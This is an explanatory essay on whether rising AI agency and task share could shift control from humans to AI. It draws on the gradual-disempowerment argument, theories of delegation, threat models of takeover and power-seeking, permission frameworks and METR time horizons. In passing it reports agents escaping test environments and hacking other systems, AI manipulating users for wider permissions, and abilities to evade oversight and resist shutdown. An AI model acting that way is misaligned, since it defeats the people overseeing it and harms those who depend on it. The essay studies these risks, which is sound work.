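# When Growing AI Agency and Task Share Would Transfer Control from Humans to AI

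## What control is and what would count as handing it over

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out long pieces of work without a person directing each step. They do a growing share of the tasks that people used to do for pay, and they increasingly talk and behave like people. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance disagree about where this leads. Some expect these three trends to gradually reduce human influence over the economy, culture and government without an AI system seizing power at any one moment, which they call gradual disempowerment. Others see the trends as large-scale delegation of the kind that owners, voters and ministers have always practised, and a few would deliberately put AI systems in charge. The dispute is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use the word "control" to mean several different things.

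### The three trends

AI agency is the degree to which an AI system pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each step. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* similarly defines agentic systems as ones that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". Neither definition specifies who chose the goal or who can stop the work. A coding agent that runs all night on one instruction has a lot of agency, but its user can still delete the whole result the next morning.

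*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for companies that use AI agents in their supply chains, distinguishes an agent's authority from its autonomy. Authority determines which decisions the agent may make, while autonomy is how independently it carries them out. An agent that reorders printer paper with nobody watching has a lot of autonomy but hardly any authority. The reverse is true of an agent that picks a car maker's suppliers while a manager reads every choice.

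Task share is the fraction of economically useful tasks that AI does instead of people. It can rise without transferring control. Steam engines took over much of the pumping in deep mines, but people still ran the mining companies. Some of the tasks that AI takes on, however, are themselves decisions, such as which applicant gets a loan. Handing these to AI does transfer some control, and how much depends on whether anybody can see the decisions and reverse them.

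Human-like behaviour concerns how a system comes across to its users. It may well give the system influence over them, but such influence can be harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, assesses disempowerment by whether a person still sees the world accurately and still judges and acts by their own values. It does not count a change in behaviour alone as disempowerment.

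### Control as setting and getting goals

Official definitions of "loss of control" mostly concern people's control over particular AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The paper also reports a distinction between active loss of control, where the AI system undermines its overseers, and passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. But a town could lose its say over its own affairs even with a working off switch for every model it uses, if nobody dares to press the switch.

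*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what people can do. Being in control means being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieving them, which the paper shortens to the "setting and getting of goals". A plan to travel faster than light doesn't meet this definition because nobody can attain it. A plan to win the lottery without cheating doesn't either, because although somebody wins, nobody can do it reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, since the sun would come up anyway.

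The sunrise condition matters for AI because people whom AI systems kept fed, housed and entertained might have everything they wanted and control none of it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which models mathematically how an AI adviser can reduce the power of the person it advises, builds the same idea into its measure of power. The measure has to track "steering, not luck", meaning the ability to change outcomes, regardless of how valuable the outcomes already within reach are.

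Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control, and they use the example of a delivery company with trucks and drivers in much of their explanation.

1. The company must be able to set goals and reset them. A road closes, next-day delivery becomes impossible, and the company has to aim at something else.
2. It needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It finds out where the parcels are, chooses what to do, does it, and looks again.
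3. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs its plans. The technical term, from the cyberneticist Ashby, is requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
4. The goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole at the points where they meet. A driver who wants to learn the guitar after work poses no problem. A driver who wants to skip the distant addresses does.

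There is a trade-off between capacity and fit. A delivery driver with wide discretion can find a way around a closed road, but can also spend the afternoon at the beach. Strict rules that prevent this may also leave parcels undelivered when a road is closed. Companies face the same trade-off as AI agency grows. A system that takes more steps without direction can handle more problems, but there is also more room for its goals to differ from the company's.

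On this account, control always belongs to someone and concerns a particular goal. The delivery company controls when parcels arrive but not how each driver steers. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* to show how much control can differ between levels. The captain lost the ship and his life. Some passengers lost their belongings and couldn't arrive on time, but still achieved the goals they cared about most, staying alive and reaching America. The claim that "humans are losing control to AI" therefore needs to specify which humans and what they are losing control of. A hospital manager who lets an AI system draw up the staff rota has given up control of the rota, but may have gained control of the hospital by having more time to run it.

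Control that one group loses may go to other people rather than to AI. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which is about who decides what in organisations, argues that an AI agent with no ambition of its own is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. If so, a firm that replaces its clerks with agents moves control from the clerks to whoever configures the agents. This is power concentration, in which a few people gain control at the expense of most others. It differs from AI gaining control from all people, though the clerks might experience both in the same way.

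Chin and colleagues argue that humans can also lose control without any AI system acquiring it. Fake evidence is now easy to generate and hard to check. A court that receives too much of it loses some of its ability to establish what happened, but no AI system gains that ability. They also cite a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault at one of them could leave many firms at once unable to do what they set out to do.

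The definition has weaknesses. Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what "plausible" and "reliable" mean. People who limited their ambitions to what AI-run institutions offered would still set and achieve goals, so they would appear to be in control. Requiring that they be able to set *different* goals only partly solves this problem, because it is hard to observe goals that people no longer think of setting.

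Scale is the other difficulty. A company has a board and a plan, whereas humanity, as Chin and colleagues accept, has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Some critics say that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. The best counterexample in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* is the ozone layer. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. This is a favourable case, with one measurable quantity and one family of chemicals, but it shows that humanity can set a goal and achieve it.

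### Three ways to be disempowered

Chin and colleagues' concept of losing control includes a truck driver skidding on a wet road, so it is far broader than the fear that AI might disempower humanity. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) divides that fear into three parts.

Domination is illegitimate power over others. Having power over someone means being able to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. A basketball coach who decides the training and positions, with the team's consent and for its good, has power over the players without dominating them. AI systems that forced people to work for them would be dominating those people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, for instance because AI systems have taken so many resources that people can no longer get food and shelter. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the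 course of civilisation. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and flourishing there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which no human has a say.

Nobody in that last example goes hungry or takes orders, and Bales admits that some would not call it disempowerment. But this form is the closest to the worry about gradual change, because people can live comfortably under it.

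Bales also argues that AI can gain power without humans losing any. Domination always has a victim, but the power to do things can grow without harming anyone: a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients become healthier. Rising AI capability is, in the first instance, power to do things. An argument that it will disempower humans needs a further premise, for example that AI systems will use their abilities to gain power over people or take resources that people need.

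Bales's paper is about takeover, in which AI systems seize power, and it mostly assumes that those systems seek power and have no concern for human flourishing. It mentions but sets aside the possibility that widespread AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. The three forms are still useful names for where a slow process might end. Bales's arguments for expecting them apply much less well to such a process, because many depend on AI systems having vast, open-ended goals, and Bales considers the case for such systems speculative even in a takeover.

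### Delegation and handoff

Delegation means giving another agent work or decisions while keeping the power to check, change or withdraw the assignment. People have handed over control once they no longer set the goals, or can no longer correct or withdraw what they delegated.

Suppose the delivery company has a single owner, who hires a manager. In the first year, the owner reads the accounts every month and telephones the depots. The manager makes nearly all the decisions, but this is still delegation because the owner could dismiss the manager on Friday and have a replacement on Monday. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in managers' decisions, finds that the main economic theories of delegation likewise assume that the organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them.

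By the fifth year, business is good and the owner has stopped reading the accounts. No contract has changed, and the owner could still dismiss the manager but would no longer know when to. This is still delegation, but with poor oversight, which the owner could fix by spending a few weekends reading the accounts.

By the tenth year, only the manager knows what the company has promised its customers. The drivers take instructions from nobody else, and the deputies who might have stepped in have left. The owner still has every right they had in the first year but cannot safely use any of them, because dismissing the manager would close the company. Control has been handed over, although nobody decided to do so. The manager need not have schemed, and may be very good at the job.

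*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An owner who knows too little to judge a manager's proposals will approve them for fear of choosing something worse, so the manager has real authority even though the owner keeps formal authority.

The online essay *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives the example of a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind. The essay distinguishes handing off decisions from handing off trust. In principle, AI systems could make all the important decisions while humans and other AI systems monitored them so closely that nobody had to rely on their good behaviour. A commenter on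 the essay raises a harder case, in which a president makes every decision personally but bases it on briefings written by an AI system. The commenter thinks this starts to look like "decision handoff in disguise".

Control doesn't have to be transferred all or nothing. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to each action, so one party may propose or execute while another approves, redirects, stops or reassigns. The power to stop and reassign distinguishes delegation from handoff far better than the number of decisions passed down. The owner in the first year had kept that power while passing down almost everything else.

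An AI system that acts as a manager can become hard to remove. Chin and colleagues note that an organisation that has paid a lot for a system may be reluctant to change its goals, because changing or replacing the system is so expensive. In rarer cases nobody can switch the system off, for instance because it runs on a blockchain. They advise introducing AI systems slowly and reversibly, so that the systems can be "promoted, demoted, or even fired".

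Whether a handoff of control has happened is a separate question from whether it is bad. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a deliberate handoff as a strategy for managing AI risk, in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of developing their successors, handle outside risks and make the strategic decisions. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, another research organisation, discusses whether the best future is one in which AI makes most of the high-stakes decisions.

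### When the loss is permanent

Even in the tenth year, the owner might recover control by training a deputy or accepting a bad year while a new manager learned the business. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts living people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation or an interruption of control is not enough by itself.

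The notation also separates the two parts. H is people's effective influence at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong. Q is the probability of avoiding permanent loss once some hazardous process is under way. It is written Q = P(not E | F), where E is the permanent loss of meaningful agency and F is the process. Q is a forecast, so even a very low value does not mean that the loss has happened. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the symbols are mainly useful for not confusing the two. An owner who has no say today but has a promising deputy has a low H and a high Q. Surveys showing that officials defer to AI advice would be evidence about H. Learning anything about Q would require knowing whether the officials could still do the work, whether a substitute existed, and who would block a change.

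Sienicki and Sienicki concede that deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests are represented remains a value judgement. Small cases require this judgement too. To tell whether control has moved, one has to ask who sets the goals, who can check the work, who can change or leave the arrangement, and whose interests the result serves. The size of an AI system's task share and the number of hours it can work alone don't answer these questions. The answers can also point to different conclusions about control. In the tenth year, a loyal manager may be earning excellent profits for an owner who has lost all say. A dishonest manager could have been robbing the owner in the first year, when the owner still had every power to stop it.

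## How the gradual-disempowerment argument runs

The delivery company's owner lost control to a manager who never schemed to get it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argue that whole societies could lose control to AI in a similar way. A shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), followed at that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning.

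### The six claims

The paper is about large systems, such as economies, states and cultures, that people influence and that shape people's lives. The first five of its six claims are premises, and the sixth is the conclusion.

1. These systems are fairly well aligned with people today. They broadly reward and produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thinking, which aligns them implicitly.
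3. If the systems come to depend less on people's work and thinking, people will be less able to align them in either way, and the results might drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do and make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate it in the others. A company can use its wealth to get friendlier regulation, for example, and then use the regulation to get wealthier.
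6. If the systems become more and more misaligned, especially together, people will probably end up unable to command meaningful resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case they could not even keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the claims with a story. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers. The firm and the politicians benefit, so their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had a far better business strategy. Government officials find that they don't understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. Then the first signs appear that the systems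 have been pursuing proxies, meaning stand-ins for success that don't quite match what is good for people.

The board in this story, like the company owner in the tenth year, still has the right to decide, but using it would be too damaging. The early adopters, by contrast, gain control at other people's expense. A society could therefore go through a period of concentrated power before AI systems controlled anything their owners didn't, and that period might never end.

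### Why it matters that institutions need people

In a town that lives off one coal mine, the mine's owner might pay for a clinic because sick miners can't dig coal, and for a school because the mine will need foremen who can read. The townspeople have explicit steering when they vote for a mayor or choose between two grocers, but they never voted for the clinic or the school. Much of what they have comes from implicit alignment, meaning that the owner provides it because he needs their labour.

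Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit alignment matters more than people realise and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Their summary goes further than claim 2, arguing that institutions have stayed aligned with people *only* because thriving economies, states and cultures needed human participation. One way to reconcile the two is that explicit steering also works because institutions depend on people. Most people buy things with their wages, and a government that ignores an election result risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who disobey orders.

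*Gradual Disempowerment* also draws on history. States have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide, and such radical changes have sometimes taken only a few years. But even the worst states relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. Woodhouse's newsletter article *The Slow Way*, based partly on interviews with two of the paper's authors, makes a similar point about serfs and slaves, whose masters depended on their labour and so had to give them at least enough to survive on.

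That example also gives a reason to doubt the argument, because slaves were indispensable to their masters and had almost no control over anything. An institution's dependence on people's work therefore seems to guarantee them very little by itself, and something else has to explain why a nurse in a democracy has so much more say than a serf had. Votes, courts, unions and property are the obvious candidates. Many of these grew out of workers' bargaining power, which supports the argument, but institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them. It is very hard to test whether these would, because there is no society without implicit alignment to study.

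Some critics dispute claim 1. In *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a self-described newcomer to AI safety doubts that institutions are "fairly aligned" even now. The essay cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests. The essay also cites literacy tests in which the share of American adults at the lowest levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

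Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this criticism in a footnote, where they say they don't consider existing institutions just or fully satisfying to people. Their argument requires only some alignment between institutions and people's interests that AI could threaten. As evidence of such alignment, 80,000 Hours notes that humanity has become richer, longer-lived and far more numerous. Institutions that worked against people would be unlikely to produce this. The literacy figures are weak evidence about whom institutions serve. The policy study matters more, because if majorities already lose most of their conflicts with elites, voting is a weak safeguard when work no longer gives people leverage.

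### What the three trends contribute

AI agency, task share and human-like behaviour all bear on the "if" part of claim 3. When AI does more of the tasks, institutions need less human work. When it pursues goals for longer without direction, they need fewer people to direct it. Human-like behaviour lets AI also replace people in areas such as art and companionship, which the argument explicitly includes. But none of the three trends establishes the "then" part, that people would lose influence as a result.

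Even the "if" doesn't follow automatically from a growing task share. Suppose machines take over nearly all the work in the mine, but six electricians keep the pumps running and nobody can replace them. The owner now depends completely on those six, who can probably demand more than all four hundred workers could before, while the other 394 have lost their leverage. Workers' leverage therefore depends on whether AI can replace the people who remain, as well as on how much of the work it does. Douglas told Woodhouse that if AI gets capable enough, "there won't be anything that only humans can do". That is a much stronger condition than a growing task share, and it makes claim 3 much more plausible.

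Part of claim 3 is true almost by definition. Implicit alignment is the alignment that comes from dependence on people, so less dependence means less of it. The other part, that people would also lose their explicit means of steering or at least could not strengthen them enough to compensate, needs an argument.

Suppose, then, that machines replace all the miners, including the electricians. Whether the clinic closes depends on several things that claim 3 leaves out. To get from "institutions rely less on people" to "people influence them less", the argument needs further premises along these lines:

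- People don't own enough of the AI systems, or of what the systems produce, to make up for the income and influence they used to get from work. If the townspeople owned most of the mine, they could simply decide to keep the clinic.
- The law doesn't preserve their influence, either because it changes or because nobody enforces it. A statute could oblige the mine to fund a clinic regardless of profit, but somebody has to command the police who enforce it.
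- Nobody acting for them can supervise the AI systems well enough to notice a harmful decision and reverse it.
- They can't coordinate. A mine that pays for a clinic has higher costs than one that doesn't, so it may go bankrupt unless every mine has to follow the same rule.
- Those who still run the institutions don't look after other people anyway, out of kindness, habit or concern for their reputation.

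Kulveit and colleagues argue for some of these premises. On coordination, they expect that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will lose out to those who don't. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and the rules. On law, they argue that a state living mainly off taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. They may be right, but these are claims about markets and politics, and a rising task share is not evidence for them. An economy could automate nine tenths of its work with or without widely shared ownership and strict supervision.

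People can keep their influence after institutions stop needing their work, provided that ownership and law protect it. Hardly any employer needs retired people, for example, but they vote, own houses and have claims on pension funds, and governments are careful not to upset them. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live in societies that still need workers, and that workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire one day. This seems right in that we can't infer from pensioners what would happen if everyone retired at once. But the defender still has to explain how ownership and voting rights would fail, rather than assume that they would disappear along with the jobs.

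### From misaligned institutions to powerless people

Claim 4 doesn't depend on claim 3. It concerns how well AI pursues bad incentives, so it could hold even if institutions needed people as much as ever. A foreman told to cut costs might refuse to dump waste in the river, or might tell a newspaper about the dumping. An AI system given the same instruction might instead find every legal way to dump the waste. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests that AI systems could outcompete people partly because they can follow directions more ruthlessly. But an environmental inspector can use AI too. Claim 4 is only that AI may make matters worse overall, which would require it to help those who chase harmful rewards more than it helps those who try to stop them.

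Claim 5 has a similar gap. If economies, states and cultures influence one another, a healthy one can help repair the others, as when an elected government taxes or breaks up a monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues consider this possibility but expect the economic pressure to be stronger.

The conclusion covers two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to meet their basic needs. These roughly match what Bales calls disenfranchisement and incapacitation.

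A calculation with made-up numbers shows how relative and absolute disempowerment can differ. Suppose that people's share of all income falls from 100% to 10% while the economy grows twentyfold. People then have twice as much income as before (0.1 × 20 = 2), but little say over what the economy produces. Suppose also that AI-run companies want so much land and electricity that the price of food and housing rises fivefold. People can then afford only 40% of the food and housing they could before (2 ÷ 5 = 0.4). Relative disempowerment therefore leads to absolute disempowerment only if people face competition for things they can't live without and have no secure claim to those things. For example, a family could still feed itself if it owned a farm and could rely on a court to defend its title.

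Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition because human flourishing takes a lot of resources, even relative to the world's total. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud adds that there could be moral pressure too. The resources that keep one "legacy human" alive might instead run simulations of perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally superior, so supporting the human would start to look irresponsible. His argument is speculative, and it requires people or institutions to accept that such beings have a better claim to those resources.

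Relative disempowerment alone may not be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours grants that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI systems run for them, and lists this as one reason not to prioritize the problem. It is concerned about an unintentional handover that few people would endorse. The argument also requires the loss to last. Kulveit and colleagues call it "effectively irreversible" in the conference version, but neither kind of disempowerment is irreversible by definition.

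The claims are worded cautiously. Outcomes "might" drift, AI "may" follow bad incentives, and misalignment in one system "can" aggravate it in another. Together, the six claims support the view that gradual disempowerment could happen and deserves attention, but they don't provide a forecast. Multiplying a probability for each step could give a figure well below the true one. Four steps at 70% each would give about 24%, but that calculation assumes the steps are independent, and according to claim 5, one failure makes the next more likely.

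### Earlier versions and what they assume about AI motives

The phrase predates the paper. In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website, Eisenpress (2024) asked whether an AI takeover could happen gradually. The idea is older still, and its versions differ a lot in how much they rely on AI systems wanting anything.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a failure in two parts, which differs from the usual picture of a powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise. In the slow part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. For example, a police force with a target for reported crime might meet it by discouraging people from reporting crimes. The AI systems in this part only pursue the measure and do not seek power. In the other part, training produces "greedy" patterns of behaviour aimed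 at expanding their own influence. This power-seeking, which no developer asked for, can end in a sudden breakdown.

A difficulty for the slow part, and for the 2025 paper after it, is that people who notice they are pursuing the wrong measure can choose a better one. A permanent loss therefore requires something to stop them. AI systems that resisted correction would stop them, but then the argument would depend on power-seeking after all. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect people to lack the leverage and unity to make the change.

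*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) shifted attention from individual AI systems to the processes they take part in. A robust agent-agnostic process runs in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. Critch's examples include wars and economies. In one kind of story, automated companies trade with one another until they need nothing from any company outside their network. They need no motive beyond doing their jobs under competition, and replacing one of them with a more restrained company would achieve little, because a rival would take over its business. But if every company in the network still served its human shareholders, Critch would have to explain when the shareholders began to lose.

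Two works from 2025 are closer to Kulveit and colleagues' version. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, includes a passage on the "erosion of control", in which competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they can't manage without them. This can happen even if the systems have no hostile aims. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. People misusing AI can cause many of those harms, so the motives of AI systems matter little. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends in collapse, but the institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* might keep working very efficiently without serving people.

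### What the authors do not claim

Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that AI systems will coordinate to seize power, and their argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. Retellings sometimes add power-seeking anyway. Woodhouse imagines an AI system that diverts revenue from people to buy computing power that would make it better at reading X-rays. That system would be acquiring resources for its own goal, which is the older worry about misaligned AI. In the paper's version, the hospital's managers could buy the extra computing power themselves because a competing hospital had just done so.

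*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't claim to have measured any loss of control so far. It calls for research to estimate the degree of disempowerment, and 80,000 Hours lists metrics of human and AI influence among the paper's proposals. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report for 2026 judged current AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. According to Axios, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, although some agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. A system would need most of these abilities to rebel, but people could come to depend on systems that had hardly any of them, so the judgement isn't strong evidence against gradual disempowerment.

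"Gradual Disempowerment" makes stronger claims about remedies. It argues that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. The second claim is more contested, since AI systems that did what their users wanted might help those users see the problem coming and avoid it.

The argument reached a wider audience in October 2026 through Shaun Raviv's CBS News article, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Researchers told CBS that the time to prepare is now, and one called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that evaluates the role of robots in the workplace, ranked it above all other concerns and said that many people feel powerless because a solution would take the whole of society. Landymore (2026) summarised the article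 a day later in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, and also quoted the paper itself as saying that no deliberate scheme is necessary because the value people see in AI is incentive enough.

Some of the paper's authors hold more pessimistic views than those in the paper. Krueger told Woodhouse that the process would take place over the next five years, put the chance of extinction above 50% and said "We just need to stop". In Imagining the Digital Future's *mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), one of the paper's authors calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI and thinks that extinction could be more likely than not, either suddenly or gradually. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, is "very uncertain" about how likely the gradual scenarios are. The six claims contain no dates or probabilities, so these estimates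 rest on the forecasters' judgement of how quickly AI will improve and how people will respond.

Landymore cites as early signs students who let AI do their thinking and hikers who were stranded on a dangerous mountain on a trip AI had planned. These examples concern individuals' judgement, whereas the six claims are about institutions. A hiker who follows a bad AI itinerary has made a serious mistake, but can still plan the next trip without AI.

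## What AI agents can do and what they are permitted to do

The AI system that planned the hikers' trip could only advise them, and they did the walking themselves. An AI agent can carry out its own plan, which makes longer and more independent work look like a step towards the handoff that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An agent still acts through tools that people have connected it to and, as long as the safeguards hold, within limits that people have set. A company can replace its agent with a far more capable one without granting any more authority, or give its existing agent much more authority in an afternoon.

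### One agent, two sets of permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is about keeping AI systems under human control. What a system is able and inclined to do matters for this, but Stix and colleagues think that researchers understand these intrinsic factors too poorly to build policy on them. They concentrate on three factors outside the system:

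- Deployment context is the system's intended use together with the specific environment in which it works.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the system has available there.
- Permissions are the authorisations it has to use its capabilities through those affordances.

The International AI Safety Report for 2026 lists three closely matching factors: how critical the setting is, what the system can access, and what permissions it holds.

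Suppose the delivery company uses an agent to deal with 400 supplier invoices a month. The agent opens each invoice, compares it with the fuel and repair records, asks a depot about anything odd and works out what the company owes, taking dozens of steps without direction. In one version of the job, the agent then puts a draft payment in a queue for a clerk to send or delete, and in the other it makes the payment itself.

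| | Drafting payments | Making payments |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The accounts office, where a clerk pays | The same office, where the agent pays |
| Affordances | Invoices, company records, a queue for drafts | The same, plus a connection to the bank |
| Permissions | Read records and write drafts | Pay known suppliers up to £5,000 each |
| Effect of a wrong account number | A bad draft, which the clerk may catch | The money leaves, and the company has to try to get it back |

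The model and its skill are the same in both columns. So is nearly all of the work, since the clerk contributes one click per invoice. The difference is that a person can stop a mistaken payment before it happens in the first case, and can only try to repair the damage in the second. (The money is the company's in both, because permission to spend it isn't ownership.)

Stix and colleagues recommend steps for each factor. For the deployment context, they say a company should ask whether the stakes are high, as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and how a failure could spread to connected systems. A delivery company's accounts probably aren't high-stakes, but an agent that pays invoices on receipt could empty the account within hours if a supplier's agent sent the same invoice fifty times.

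To assess affordances, the company should ask whether the task needs the connection and list everything the connection makes possible. A bank connection that can send money may also be able to add new payees. Permissions then narrow this list according to the principle of least privilege, which means authorising only what the task requires. The company also has to weigh the benefits of less human oversight against the harm wider permissions could cause. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. Permissions can also expand through simple forgetfulness, for example if a manager raises the limit to £50,000 while the clerk is on holiday and nobody remembers to lower it.

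Permissions limit what an AI agent does only if something enforces them. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The owner keeps control in both versions of the job, because they can disconnect the agent from the bank. The drafting agent may still have a lot of real authority if the clerk approves whatever appears in the queue. Whether reviewers understand what they approve is a separate question from what the agent is permitted to do.

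The framework deals with one deployment at a time, which limits its use for studying gradual disempowerment. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain, and their most severe category, "strict" loss of control, covers outcomes such as human extinction. A thousand companies could each give their agents the least permission the task requires, and together those agents could still make most of the payments in an economy. Least privilege would have worked at every company, but we would still not know whether people had kept their influence over the economy as a whole.

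### What a time horizon measures

The most widely quoted measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time, which one can write as

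P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

The length of the tasks an agent can handle depends heavily on the reliability required. For example, a hypothetical agent with a horizon of eight hours and b equal to 1 would succeed at half of eight-hour tasks. For an 80% chance of success, a task could last at most two hours, and for a 98% chance, at most about ten minutes.

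When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

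The horizon measures how hard a task is, so a week-long horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for a week. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task. In a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Paying invoices is surely one of them. Measuring a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, far more than METR had.

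The exact figures are also uncertain. The note gives Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The trend is much more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings may not all be equally hard, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller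 advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. The METR note reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's tasks also require no knowledge of a particular company, so an agent that does well on them is like a capable freelancer on the first day, who doesn't yet know, for example, that one depot always sends its fuel receipts late.

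Work that calls for judgement is harder to score, and models are weaker at it. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use, and according to Faisal, the staff found none good enough. The best system was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

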